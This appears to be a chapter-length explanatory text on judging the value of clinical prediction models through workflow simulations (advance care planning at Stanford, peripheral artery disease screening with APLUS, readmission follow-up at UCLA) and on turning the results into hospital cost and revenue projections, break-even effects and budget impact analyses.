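The first two come from a randomized trial of palliative care consultations in hospital, with data from 2002 and 2003. In the six months after discharge, care cost $21,252 for patients who had usual care and $14,486 for patients who had a consultation. Subtracting the $1,911 cost of the consultation from the $6,766 difference leaves a saving of $4,855. Jung and colleagues multiplied the usual care cost and the saving by 1.745 to adjust for medical inflation, which gives $37,085 and $8,472. They assume that a planning conversation held by the general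 medicine team saves as much as the trial's consultations did.

The $11,646 is average annual health spending per person in the United States, while the other costs cover six months. In an earlier preprint, Jung and colleagues explained the same figure as half the annual spending of people in poor health. Either explanation gives the same result, because the figure cancels out when two strategies are compared. The gain depends on only two differences: the $8,472 saved by a conversation with the right patient and the $3,324 spent on a conversation with the wrong patient. The rule in the previous section then gives a threshold of 28%.

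Value can also be measured in units other than dollars. In a Canadian study, *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) compared four mortality models for triggering similar conversations, taking the perspective of clinicians who want more of these discussions to happen.

For example, nine patients come in on one simulated day, and three are appropriate for the conversation. The model flags two of those three and one other patient. With two true positives, one false negative, one false positive and five true negatives, the day costs $167,511. Without any conversations, it would have cost $181,131. The model therefore saves $13,620, which is $8,472 for each true positive minus $3,324 wasted on the false positive. If staff have time for only one conversation that day, the simulation counts one true positive as a false negative, and the saving drops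 to $5,148.

Jung and colleagues simulated 5,000 such days. The number of admissions varied as it had from March to August 2019, with an average of 9.4 a day and a standard deviation of 3.4. In the best case, the average cost was $17,701 per admission. That figure means little without the baseline, which is easy to work out:

**29.2% × $37,085 + 70.8% × $11,646 = about $19,070**

The best case therefore gains about $1,370 per admission over acting on nobody, or 7% of the cost. A perfect model would gain 29.2% × $8,472, or about $2,470, so the best case is a little over half of what is possible. Holding the conversation with every patient would gain only about $120, because the share of patients who are appropriate for it, 29.2%, is barely above the 28% threshold.

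### How much the limits take away

The next table shows how much of the best-case gain survived in each scenario, with the dollar amounts recalculated from the $1,370.

| Scenario | Share of best case kept | Gain per admission |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 100% | $1,370 |
| Staff can hold one conversation a day | just under 50% | under $690 |
| 30% of patients decline | just under 75% | under $1,030 |
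| Planning takes two days on average | about 75% | $1,030 |
| Planning takes four days on average | 62.5% | $860 |
| Combined: 10% decline, three conversations a day, two days on average | 66% | $900 |
| Combined, with a half-successful outpatient route | 76% | $1,040 |
| Combined, with a fully successful outpatient route | 90.5% | $1,240 |

Planning may not finish before a patient's stay ends, because the conversation often has to wait for relatives and 57% of hospital stays last three days or less. For each true positive, the simulation draws a random time to finish the planning from an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare, and compares it with the patient's actual length of stay. If planning takes two days on average, a three-day stay ends before planning is finished 22% of the time. If the average is four days, this rises to 47%.

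Through the outpatient route, patients whom staff could not reach in hospital, because of the daily limit or an early discharge, may have the conversation after they go home. Even if this route always succeeds, it doesn't restore 100%, because it cannot help the patients who declined.

Jung and colleagues also compared the outpatient route with adding one more inpatient conversation a day. At every starting capacity from one to five conversations a day, the outpatient route gained more than the extra conversation, even when it reached only half of the missed patients. This result is useful because it can guide spending on staff without any change to the model.

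### Do false alarms take up staff time?

This depends on how the simulation applies its limits. In both the preprint and the published version, Jung and colleagues apply the daily cap, refusals and early discharges only to true positives. Every false positive therefore has the conversation, costs $3,324, and uses none of the day's slots. On the nine-admission day above, staff had time for one conversation but the simulation charged for two.

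This rule makes the daily limit look less severe than it is. Suppose the model catches 75% of appropriate patients and wrongly flags 20% of the others, which would give a gain of about $1,390 per admission, close to the real best case. With 9.4 admissions a day, it would flag about 2.1 true positives and 1.3 false positives daily. If admissions arrive at random, there are four or more true positives on 15% of days, but four or more flagged patients in total on 44% of days. The 44% figure matters to staff because they can't tell true positives from false ones in advance.

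With three slots a day, the hospital keeps 85% of the gain if only true positives count against the limit. This falls to 73% if false positives also use up slots and staff see flagged patients in whatever order they come.

The same rule can also underestimate the gain. With one slot a day, it includes the cost of false positives that staff would never have had time to see. At the same fixed threshold, it keeps 23% of the gain, compared with 29% when every flagged patient counts against the slot. (Jung and colleagues report just under half because they choose a new threshold for each scenario, and a stricter threshold suits a busier team.) Giving the slot to the highest-scoring patient would save more. If that patient were always appropriate, the hospital would save $8,472 a day, or 66% of the best case.

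Jung and colleagues include a separate chart that counts every flagged patient as work. Three conversations a day would cover 23.4% of admissions on a fairly busy day, and at a threshold that flags so few patients, the gain is well short of the maximum. They use this to argue for the outpatient route. But the simulated results in the table, including the 66% and the 76%, all assume that false positives take no time.

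Mišić and colleagues avoided the problem in their readmission simulation by counting every patient the clinician sees toward the clinician's capacity, whether or not the patient turns out to need help.

### How much depends on 178 charts?

The 5,000 simulated days, almost 14 years, contain about 47,000 admissions, but these all come from the same 178 charts, each of which appears about 260 times. Simulating more days would not make up for the small number of charts. If the nurse had happened to review a different 178 patients, the share who were appropriate could easily have been 23% or 36% instead of 29.2%. For the illustrative model above, the gain would be about $950 per admission at 23% and about $1,860 at 36%.

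The simulation also adds some noise. Costs differ so much between patients that the average over 47,000 simulated admissions varies by about $50 from run to run. If two scenarios draw separate days, the difference between them varies by about $75, which is more than 5% of the best-case gain. This may explain an inconsistency in the table. If a refusal turns a true positive into a missed patient, and the false positives still cost as much as before, a 30% refusal rate should leave at most 70% of the gain, but the table shows almost 75%. Running every scenario on the same simulated days would remove most of this noise.

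Errors in the utilities are a bigger worry. Jung and colleagues raised and lowered each of the four costs by 10% and found that the best-case cost ranged from about $15,800 to $19,300 per admission. The saving varies much more proportionally because it is a small difference between large numbers. If the estimated cost of a missed patient is 10% too high and that of a true positive is 10% too low, the saving per conversation falls from $8,472 to about $1,900. With the errors reversed, it rises to about $15,000. Both combinations are among the sixteen the researchers calculated, but the paper gives only the range of total costs, not the range of savings. Jung and colleagues say that conclusions about which obstacle matters most can change with the utilities.

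They also list the nurse's judgement as a limitation, since one person's answers decide who counts as appropriate. They acknowledge that cost is a proxy. The conversation is meant to help patients get the care they want, which spending after discharge does not measure.

A few simplifications are harder to notice. The admissions figures run from March to August, so the simulation leaves out winter. It also treats each day separately. If Monday has five true positives and three slots, the other two patients never get a slot, although such patients would often still be in hospital on Tuesday. To let patients wait, a simulation has to follow each one over time.

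### APLUS

*APLUS* (Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library for simulating a model's use on past patients. The user describes the workflow in a text file, and the program runs patients through it. The library's documentation, APLUS ML's *Background*, defines four main ingredients.

States are the steps of care, such as "doctor reads alert" or "specialist assessment". Every workflow has one starting state and at least one end state, and a patient can spend a set time in each state.

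Transitions are the routes between states. Each can have a condition, which is either a probability (80% of alerts get read) or a rule (the patient's score is at least 0.5).

Resources are the capacities that patients share, such as a specialist's appointments, a budget or an MRI scanner. The user sets each resource's starting amount, its maximum, and how much it refills and how often. For example, a specialist who sees two patients a day is a resource of two that refills every day.

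Each utility applies to a state or a transition and can also have conditions, so the same treatment can have a higher utility for a patient with the disease than for one without it.

The program moves time forward in equal steps, such as days. At every step, a patient's score, chance and the remaining resources determine which transitions the patient makes, if any, and the program records the patient's path. If no appointment is free, a patient can stay in the queue and try again the next day.

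The documentation warns that users can easily leave out the instruction that makes a nurse busy. If the user writes that a patient needs a free nurse to move on, the program only checks that a nurse is free. The user also has to add an instruction that subtracts one from the nurse's capacity. Without it, one nurse can treat any number of patients, and changing the number of nurses has no effect on the result. A good test of any simulation is to cut a capacity to nearly zero and check that the benefit falls.

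### Finding blocked leg arteries

Wornow and colleagues tried the library on peripheral artery disease (PAD), in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* goes through the case. PAD affects 8 to 12 million people in the United States, and about half of them have no symptoms, so doctors often miss it. Ghanzouri, Amal and colleagues had already developed models to find it from health records, as described in *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool* (2022). The simulation uses three of these models, with AUROCs of 0.96 (deep learning), 0.91 (random forest) and 0.81 (logistic regression).

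The study simulated 500 days of clinic visits, with about 35 patients a day, using 4,452 patients who had known diagnoses and scores from all three models. The utilities are QALY weights.

| Treatment | Patient without PAD | Patient with moderate PAD | Patient with severe PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Medication | 0.95 | 0.9 | |
| Surgery | 0.7 | | 0.68 |

A patient with moderate PAD and ten years to live would therefore gain half a quality-adjusted year from medication.

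After interviews with practitioners, the researchers compared two ways of using the models. In the doctor-driven workflow, an alert appears in the patient's record during the visit. A doctor who reads it usually orders an ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure in the ankle with that in the arm. Depending on the result, the doctor does nothing, prescribes medication or refers the patient to a cardiovascular specialist.

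In the nurse-driven workflow, a central team of nurses goes through the day's scores, follows up as many patients as it has time for, and refers patients directly to the specialist. The nurses choose either the patients with the highest scores (ranked screening) or a random selection of those above a cut-off (thresholded screening). The doctors cannot rank patients because each one sees a single alert at a time and doesn't know who else will come in that day.

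In the tutorial's file for the doctor-driven workflow, the doctor reads 80% of alerts and orders the test in 95% of those cases, and 80% of referrals lead to a booking. Together, these rates mean that only 61% of flagged patients who need the specialist reach the waiting list. The specialist sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, or six a week, and a patient who has waited 30 days gives up and goes untreated.

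### Where the benefit stops growing

The appendix to the Stanford review process by Callahan and colleagues reports results for a nurse-driven workflow with a specialist who sees two patients a day. The benefit grew until the nurses could follow up three patients a day and then levelled off, because any further patients they found only joined the specialist's queue. When nurses worked from a threshold, the deep learning model did better than the other two, but its lead almost disappeared above three patients a day. With ranked screening, the three models did about equally well.

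Unless the hospital also finds more specialist time, it has no reason to pay for nurses to follow up more than about three patients a day, however many the model flags. If the nurses take only the top few of 35 ranked patients, even the weakest model probably puts enough real cases among them, so paying more for a model with an AUROC of 0.96 instead of 0.81 may bring little benefit.

In the doctor-driven workflow, by contrast, the quality of the model made a clear difference. The researchers compared the deep learning model with alerting doctors about every patient, again with two specialist places a day. The model did better only once doctors read more than 40% of alerts. The choice of patients matters only when doctors read enough alerts to fill the specialist places, because otherwise there is room for every patient who reaches the specialist.

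That 40% is hard to reach. The tutorial cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. Overriding an alert isn't quite the same as not reading it, but if doctors acted on only 4% of PAD alerts, about 3% of the flagged patients who needed a specialist would reach the waiting list. At that level, the simulation gives a hospital no reason to prefer the model over alerting doctors about every patient. The hospital would have more to gain from changing how the alerts reach people.

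The last comparison was between the two workflows, with a specialist who could see five patients a day. When doctors ignored most alerts, the nurse-driven workflow did better, even if nurses could follow up only a few patients. The doctor-driven workflow did better when doctors read nearly all alerts, unless there was plenty of nursing time. The ceiling of three patients a day does not apply here because the specialist's capacity is different.

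The researchers acknowledge that they assumed nurses never overlook a prediction, which favours the nurse-driven workflow. They also assumed doctors ignore alerts at random. Doctors who mainly ignore alerts for obviously healthy patients would do less harm than the simulated doctors, and those who ignore alerts when the clinic is busy might do more.

### What else the PAD result depends on

The harms counted in the PAD simulation are nearly the reverse of those at Stanford's general medicine service, where a false positive costs $3,324 and takes no time. In the PAD simulation, the specialist always makes the right decision, so a false positive who gets that far is never treated. The harm is mainly that the patient takes up one of the nurses' follow-ups, or an appointment that someone with PAD could have used. This is why the shortage of specialists has the largest effect on the results. A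 simulation that also counted needless tests, or the anxiety they cause, would favour the more accurate models more strongly.

The simulation also draws the index results at random, using distributions from the medical literature with an average of 0.65 for patients with PAD and 1.09 for those without it. A result below 0.9 counts as positive, so the test finds about 95% of patients with PAD and wrongly flags about 4% of the others. In a real clinic, the model and the test may tend to be wrong about the same patients. If so, drawing the results independently makes the two checks together look more accurate than they would be in practice.

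A mismatch between two cut-offs in the tutorial's published file has a surprisingly large effect. An untreated patient with an index below 0.55 counts as severe and gets a weight of 0.6. The specialist recommends surgery only below 0.45 and otherwise prescribes medication, and every patient with PAD on medication gets a weight of 0.9. So medication raises the weight of a patient with an index of 0.5 from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain six times as large as the 0.05 for moderate disease. The utility table has no value for treating severe PAD with medication. About 16% of patients with PAD fall into this range, and they account for more than half of the maximum health gain from the simulated workflow. If the Stanford runs used the same cut-offs, their results depend heavily on this group.

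A more general difficulty is that the simulation depends on knowing who really has the disease, and for PAD this comes from diagnoses in the records. When the model finds a patient whose PAD nobody has noticed, the simulation records a false positive, which makes the model look worse than it is. But doctors found the patients with recorded diagnoses without the model's help, and under the baseline of acting on nobody, they all count as untreated. This error favors the model, and the two do not cancel in any predictable way. Stanford's nurse avoided the problem by reading charts, but this limited the sample to 178.

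### Rare diseases and generated patients

The same difficulty will affect a study planned for 2026. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a research protocol, concerns an inherited disorder that makes joints unusually flexible and often goes undiagnosed. The researchers plan to build a model that recognises likely patients from their health records, then put it into APLUS to simulate the path to a diagnosis, including specialist availability, clinic capacity and the share of patients who return for follow-up.

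The researchers plan to extend APLUS to a disease for which the shortage of specialists may well matter more than the model's accuracy. They want the results before they commit money to using the model in practice. To trust those results, they would have to estimate how many of the "false positives" are really undiagnosed patients, for example by examining a random sample of them.

All the simulations above use real patients' records, which don't change when the simulated care does. If a simulated team gives someone in intensive care antibiotics six hours earlier, the record still contains the blood pressure readings from the day the antibiotics came late. The simulation has to assume the benefit of any change in care and add it afterwards, as Jung and colleagues do with the $8,472.

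An alternative is to train a statistical model on the records to generate new patients hour by hour, with each patient's course depending on the treatment. The generated patients are called a virtual cohort. Intensive care suits this approach because monitors record so many measurements. A virtual cohort can be any size, can include more patients of a rare kind, and can be shared more easily than real records, provided the generated patients don't reproduce real ones too closely.

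But a generator learns only from past records, so generating ten thousand patients from Stanford's 178 charts would not make the 29.2% any less uncertain. A generated response to earlier antibiotics is also a prediction, and the records support it only if doctors sometimes gave antibiotics early to similar patients. If doctors gave them early mainly to the sickest patients, the generator may learn to associate early treatment with death.

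A hospital can partly test an estimate from a virtual cohort by running its predictive model on the generated patients and on real patients from a later year whose data were not used to build the generator. It can then compare the PPV, the number of patients flagged per day and the length of stay. If these differ noticeably, the simulated benefit will be wrong as well. If they match, the generator reproduces ordinary care, but the generated patients may still respond to a new treatment differently from real ones.

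## How are simulated results turned into costs and revenues?

A workflow simulation estimates the number of events averted or the gain per patient, but a finance department wants to know what the hospital will spend and receive, and in which year. A financial projection forecasts both amounts and compares them with what would happen without the model. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* first calculates the cost of acute care without the model by multiplying the number of cancer patients by the share who normally need acute care and by the average cost of an episode. The model's saving is the amount by which it lowers that total.

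### The lines of a projection

Callahan and colleagues count the costs of the AI system, the people and resources used in the workflow, and the resulting care. The table divides each of these into several lines for the readmission nurse.

| Line | When it arises | For the readmission nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Building or buying | At the start, or yearly for a licence | Licence fee |
| Integration | At the start | Connecting the model to the records, testing it on the hospital's own patients, training the nurse |
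| Maintenance | Every year | Hosting, updates, retraining |
| Monitoring | Every year | An analyst who checks the PPV and whether the nurse still uses the list |
| Follow-up staff | Grows with the number of patients followed up | The nurse's pay |
| Downstream tests and treatment | Grows with the number of patients followed up | Clinic visits that the nurse books |
| Revenue | Grows with the number of patients followed up | Payment for those visits |
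| Savings | Grows with the events averted | Readmissions that don't happen |
| Exit | At the end | Exporting data, moving staff to another system |

Integration, maintenance and monitoring cost roughly the same however many patients the model flags. A $200,000 set-up cost adds $200 per flagged patient if the model flags 1,000 patients in the first year, and $20 if it flags 10,000. Vendor fees, however, can depend on use. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixed licences from charges per use, where the vendor defines the unit and can redefine it. It advises hospitals to insist on notice when the price or the unit changes.

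The vendor's invoice also omits the cost of much of the work. At one academic health system, software that drafts clinical notes had no apparent extra cost per user, but a ten-person team supported the at least 2,400 clinicians who could use it. At $100,000 each, that team would cost $1 million a year. Some contracts also let the vendor use patient records to train products for sale, in which case a low fee may understate what the hospital has given up.

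Monitoring is easy to leave out because nothing seems to happen until something goes wrong. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a case at UW Health, an American health system that uses note-drafting software. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff noticed because they were monitoring it, and then had to redesign the template and retrain users. A monitoring budget therefore has to cover repairs as well as checks.

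Projections rarely include exit costs. Wang and Wang found only one hospital with a detailed record of permanently withdrawing such a system. This government hospital in Southeast Asia launched a chatbot for staff in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025, after low use and overlap with other systems. A five-year projection would have included nearly four more years of benefit.

### What does it cost to put one model into use?

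Callahan and colleagues put the cost of integrating a single model into a workflow at over $200,000. Their figure comes from a tool at Duke University's health system that identifies patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) reports that validating the tool and integrating it into clinical work cost $217,138. *Machine Learning in Health Care*, a later paper by Duke researchers, gives $220,000 for a tool to find patients at high risk of dialysis, but this is the same project with the number rounded, so the estimate still rests on one tool at one health system almost a decade ago.

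Sendak and colleagues also estimate that it would cost $38.8 million to bring the application to every multihospital system in the United States, about 179 times the cost of doing it once. Each health system would have to repeat the development and validation with its own records, so the cost per customer would not fall as it usually does when software spreads.

Newer figures cover different things, so they are hard to compare with Duke's. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, a paper on children's imaging, cites a report on a platform with four imaging tools that cost $1.7 million over five years, including labour and annual service fees. That is $425,000 per tool, or $85,000 per tool each year. The health system still had a net financial gain because the tools led to additional procedures. The paper predicts a loss in children's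 imaging, where there are fewer scans to spread the cost over. It also notes that nobody appears to have published a full analysis of costs, from evaluation before use to safety monitoring afterwards.

Hospitals that run AI on their own computers pay for staff and equipment instead of licences. Natarajan and colleagues cite one case with salaries above $100,000 a year and servers costing more than $200,000. That case involved generative AI, and a readmission model needs far less computing power, so the salary figure is more relevant.

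Some analysts have to assume a price because no real one exists. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean analysis of software that predicts deaths in intensive care, uses a cost of about $890 per admission. The developer supplied this assumption because Korea has no fee for AI monitoring. The closest comparison was a set of existing fees for electronic monitoring that total about $54 a day, so $890 would cover more than 16 days of it.

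In *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care*, Morse, Bagley and Shah (2020) call deployment cost an underappreciated barrier and propose three criteria for estimating it early. A hospital that considers integration only after building the model has already spent much of the money.

### The Los Angeles simulation in dollars

Mišić and colleagues show how to convert simulated results into money, and they publish enough numbers for readers to check each step. They compared four ways of choosing patients at UCLA's Ronald Reagan Medical Center. Two are the regression models described earlier, with and without laboratory results, and two are published scores, LACE and HOSPITAL. The simulated clinician sees up to eight patients a day and works either on Mondays, on Mondays and Wednesdays, or on all five weekdays.

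The clinician earns $75 an hour and spends an hour with each patient. The simulation covers 847 days, or 121 weeks, so a Monday service costs 121 weeks × 8 hours × $75 = $72,600. The researchers add 25% for benefits when the clinician works more than 20 hours a week, which brings the cost of a five-day service to $453,750.

To price the readmissions, they look up the national average cost for each patient's diagnosis. If a patient has several diagnoses, they take the most expensive. With the laboratory model, the Monday clinician sees 258 patients who later return, and their readmissions cost $3,745,900 in total. The net saving is:

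**net saving = assumed effect × cost of those readmissions − clinician's pay**

At the assumed effect of 10%, this comes to $374,590 − $72,600, or about $302,000. The next table gives the result for each model and schedule.

| Model | AUROC | Returning patients seen, Mondays only | Net saving, Mondays only | Net saving, two days | Net saving, five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.854 | 258 | $302,000 | $469,000 | $524,000 |
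| Regression without them | 0.728 | 155 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $273,000 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | $59,000 | $113,000 | $208,000 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | $53,000 | $106,000 | $181,000 |

The regression without laboratory results, LACE, and HOSPITAL have nearly the same AUROC, but on Mondays the regression saves more than twice as much as either of the others. LACE and HOSPITAL scores are available only on the day of discharge. About 26 surgical patients go home on an average day, so a Monday clinician using either score has to choose eight of the patients going home that day, many of them at low risk. With the regression, the clinician can choose from everyone recovering in the hospital. The clinician sees about 850 patients with either LACE or the regression, but 18% of those chosen using the regression return to the hospital, compared with 11% of those chosen using LACE.

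Having the score earlier is worth about $91,000 on a Monday-only schedule and about $65,000 on a five-day one. *Beyond predictive metrics*, the researchers' plain-language account, notes that the choice of model would make no difference if the clinician could see every patient.

### How large must the effect be to break even?

The net saving is zero when the saving on readmissions equals the clinician's pay, which gives:

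**break-even effect = clinician's pay / cost of the readmissions among patients seen**

For the laboratory model on Mondays, this is $72,600 / $3,745,900, or 1.9%. For HOSPITAL it is $72,600 / $1,252,400, or 5.8%. The same division gives the rest of the table.

| Model | Mondays only | Two days | Five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 1.9% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Regression without them | 3.3% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
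| LACE | 5.5% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| HOSPITAL | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.1% |

A better model lowers the effect the clinician must achieve to break even. Since the real effect is unknown, a model that breaks even at 2% is much safer than one that needs 6%. At an effect of 5%, LACE and HOSPITAL lose money on all three schedules, and they still do at 10% if the clinician costs twice as much.

The effect needed to break even rises with the number of days worked because each extra day reaches patients at lower risk. With the laboratory model, 30% of the patients seen on a Monday-only schedule return to hospital. Adding Wednesday brings in about 840 more patients, of whom 20% return, and adding the other three days brings in about 2,500 more, of whom 10% return.

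The second day adds $167,000 to the net saving, but the next three days together add only $55,000, because they save another $363,000 on readmissions and cost another $309,000 in pay. The five-day service as a whole breaks even at an effect of 4.6%, but the three added days need 8.5%. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss this difference. If the true effect were 7%, the five-day service would still have a net saving of about $231,000, but the two-day service would have saved $285,000.

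The simulation makes the longer schedule look somewhat worse than it is. The records cover patients admitted in 2017 and 2018, but the simulated clinician is paid until the last of them goes home, almost four months into 2019, even though hardly any patients are left to see by then. Without those months, the Monday service would cost about $10,000 less and the five-day service about $63,000 less. The three extra days would then add nearly $100,000, which is still modest for three days of work a week over two years.

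### What remains after the set-up cost?

Mišić and colleagues leave out the cost of acquiring the data and setting up the model for live use. They say that a hospital could spread the cost of the data system over other tools. If this project alone had to pay $200,000, the laboratory model's net saving would drop to about $102,000 on Mondays, $269,000 with two days and $324,000 with five. The regression without laboratory results would lose $49,000 on Mondays, but save $34,000 with two days and $73,000 with five.

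Charging LACE the same setup cost would be unfair because staff can calculate it without new software. If LACE costs nothing to set up, the laboratory model's advantage over it on Mondays is only about $42,000 over the 847 days. The advantage is $157,000 with two days a week and $116,000 with five.

These figures leave out maintenance and monitoring. After the set-up cost, the Monday service has about $44,000 a year left to pay for them, less than half of one data scientist's salary. However, 847 days is a short time to recover a one-off cost. If the service kept saving $130,000 a year for five years, it would save about $650,000 before set-up, or $450,000 after it. Maintenance at $90,000 a year would use up the whole $450,000.

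Including the set-up cost also raises the laboratory model's break-even effect from 1.9% to 7.3% on the Monday-only schedule. The break-even effect is 5.6% on the two-day schedule and 6.7% on the five-day schedule. This removes most of the margin below the assumed 10% effect, and at an effect of 5% the model loses money on every schedule.

The published confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the net saving. For the laboratory model on Mondays, before the set-up cost, the interval runs from $258,000 to $335,000, but it reflects only variation in which patients were sampled and assumes an effect of exactly 10%. The net saving is $115,000 if the effect is 5%, and $602,000 if it is 18%, the average in the meta-analysis the researchers cite.

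Diao and colleagues point out that the workflow is speculative, so it can't be checked against data, and that a single nurse practitioner may be unrealistic for a 520-bed hospital. Hiring more staff would move the hospital towards the right-hand columns of the table, where a better model has a proportionally smaller advantage.

### Stanford's five-year projection

Mišić and colleagues add up all costs and revenues over one period. Stanford's projection for screening patients for peripheral artery disease has separate columns for the deployment year and each of the next five years. Callahan and colleagues published it as a sample report that omits the dollar amounts but keeps the structure and most of the reasoning.

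Much of the revenue comes from newly diagnosed patients who go on to have cardiovascular procedures. Most of the cost comes from maintaining the model and from vascular surgery, which loses money. The projection shows a high profit in the deployment year and a growing margin after that, as outpatient visits increase. Stanford treats the projection as preliminary until a pilot supplies better numbers.

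The forecast depends on several assumptions:

- The mix of diagnoses stays as it was over the past five years, and so do the shares of patients who have an ankle-brachial test, a CT scan or vascular surgery.
- The model keeps flagging the same share of patients, with the same PPV.
- Outpatient visits grow as Stanford opens clinics, and so does the number of eligible patients.
- The clinics keep about 76% of their patients.
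- The capacity of ultrasound technicians and specialists grows every year.
- Finding PAD leads to other heart and blood vessel procedures, which count as revenue of the project.

If a screening programme works, its PPV is unlikely to stay constant. Once doctors have found many of the undiagnosed patients, fewer remain among those still to be screened, so the PPV falls and the model should flag fewer people. New patients would slow this decline, but they alone would not justify a forecast of rising margins.

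The report is also inconsistent about the number of patients. The eligible population grows every year in the list of assumptions, but the summary describes a projected decline that may reduce profitability.

Stanford then raised each input by 10% to see how much the year-five profit changed. A higher flag rate or PPV increased the profit, and a higher retention rate reduced it. Profit barely changed with inflation, salaries, operating costs or the size of the eligible population.

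The report does not explain why keeping more patients would reduce the profit. A likely reason is that the project earns money mainly from new diagnoses, and a clinic that keeps its patients has fewer unscreened people coming in. The flag rate matters partly because the hospital is paid for testing flagged patients, including those who turn out not to have PAD. More flags would help patients less if the specialists were already fully booked, as in the workflow simulation.

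Varying every input by the same 10% can also mislead. A 10% increase raises an inflation rate of 3% to only 3.3%, which could hardly change any forecast, but a PPV measured on past records can easily be wrong by much more than 10%. Varying each input over its plausible range would be more useful.

### The same layout with numbers

Because Stanford's amounts are missing, the readmission nurse can serve as the example instead. Suppose the hospital pays Duke's set-up cost of $217,000, plus $120,000 a year for the nurse, $100,000 a year for the software and $50,000 a year for half of a data scientist's time for monitoring. In the first year, the programme averts only half as many readmissions as planned because the nurse is still learning the job and the list still has faults. The calculation uses constant prices and counts every averted readmission as a full saving.

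| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | −217 | | | | | |
| Readmissions averted | | 195 | 390 | 390 | 390 | 390 |
| Nurse | | −120 | −120 | −120 | −120 | −120 |
| Software | | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Monitoring | | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Net for the year | −217 | −75 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Running total | −217 | −292 | −172 | −52 | 68 | 188 |

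The first estimate for this programme was a gain of $170,000 a year, which would be $850,000 over five years. Including set-up, monitoring and a slow start reduces the total to $188,000, and the hospital does not recover its costs until the fourth year. Economists discount later amounts, often by 3% a year, because money now is worth more than money later. That lowers the total to $143,000.

Changing one input by 10% shows which assumptions matter. The total falls to $138,000 if the software costs 10% more and to $128,000 if the nurse does. If either the PPV is 27% instead of 30%, or a call prevents 13.5% of readmissions instead of 15%, the programme averts a tenth fewer readmissions and the total falls to about $13,000. Finding out whether the calls work would therefore help the project more than negotiating a lower licence fee.

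Raising the flag rate, which matters so much at Stanford, would change nothing here, because the nurse has no time to call anyone else.

### Budget impact and cost-effectiveness

Both the Stanford projection and the nurse's table are budget impact analyses. A budget impact analysis covers only the financial consequences of adoption for a particular setting or payer (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025, *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*). A cost-effectiveness analysis compares the costs and health effects of two or more options, often over patients' whole lives.

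A model can lose money for a hospital and still be good value for society. Suppose a sepsis model costs a hospital $300,000 a year more than it saves, and patients gain five quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year from it. Each QALY costs $60,000, which is good value if society is willing to pay $100,000. The hospital still has to find $300,000 every year, and the QALYs do not appear in its accounts. Analysts can also leave QALYs out on purpose. *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs* does not put a value on the lives saved by earlier sepsis treatment or count costs after discharge, so it probably understates the case for acting on sepsis alerts.

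El Arab and Al Moosa's review includes a cost-effectiveness study and a budget study of software that looks for undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, in British primary care. The cost-effectiveness study follows people aged 50 and over for life and finds a low cost of roughly £4,800 to £5,500 per QALY. The budget study covers people aged 65 and over for three years and projects a saving of £80.4 million for the National Health Service, but does not count QALYs. A manager could not work out either result from the other, because the studies cover different ages and time periods and compare the software with different existing screening.

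Studies also differ in whose costs they count. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* reviewed 32 evaluations of tools for assessing patients. Thirteen counted costs to society, including lost work and family carers' time. The others counted only health care costs to a payer, a national health system or the whole health sector.

Only one of the 19 studies that El Arab and Al Moosa reviewed was a budget impact analysis, the £80.4 million one, and it covered a whole country. A hospital can take event rates and treatment effects from published evaluations, but it will usually have to estimate the effect on its own budget itself.

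### How good are the published evaluations?

In *Technological Maturity and Cost Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues found that most published evaluations of clinical AI reported savings or cost-effectiveness, but only 28% included implementation costs and 57% included operating costs. Wang and Wang give the number of evaluations as 117, so about 33 included implementation costs. Many also evaluated technology that was still immature.

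Leaving out a cost always makes the result look better. For the nurse's programme, removing set-up and monitoring from the table would raise the five-year total from $188,000 to $655,000. El Arab and Al Moosa found that studies often underreported infrastructure and that only four of 19 included indirect costs, and they conclude that the reported benefits may be overstated.

Cost estimates also often leave out software failures. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review of AI that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, found that few studies modelled technical outages, algorithm errors or poor images that staff have to retake. A readmission model has similar problems, since the hospital still pays the nurse if the list fails to arrive one morning.

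*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Financial Systems in Healthcare* scored six evaluations with a standard checklist. Three did not clearly state and justify their perspective, meaning whose costs and revenues they counted, and some had no sensitivity analysis.

A newer reporting standard, CHEERS-AI, is meant to fix some of this. In *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards For Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, Saygin Avsar, Elvidge and colleagues (2025) describe extending an existing checklist for health economic evaluations, inviting 119 experts to score possible items in a three-stage survey. A checklist can show that an evaluation leaves out integration or monitoring costs, but someone still has to measure them, and in 2024 Stanford used the figure Duke published in 2017.

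## When does a projected saving become real money, and for whom?

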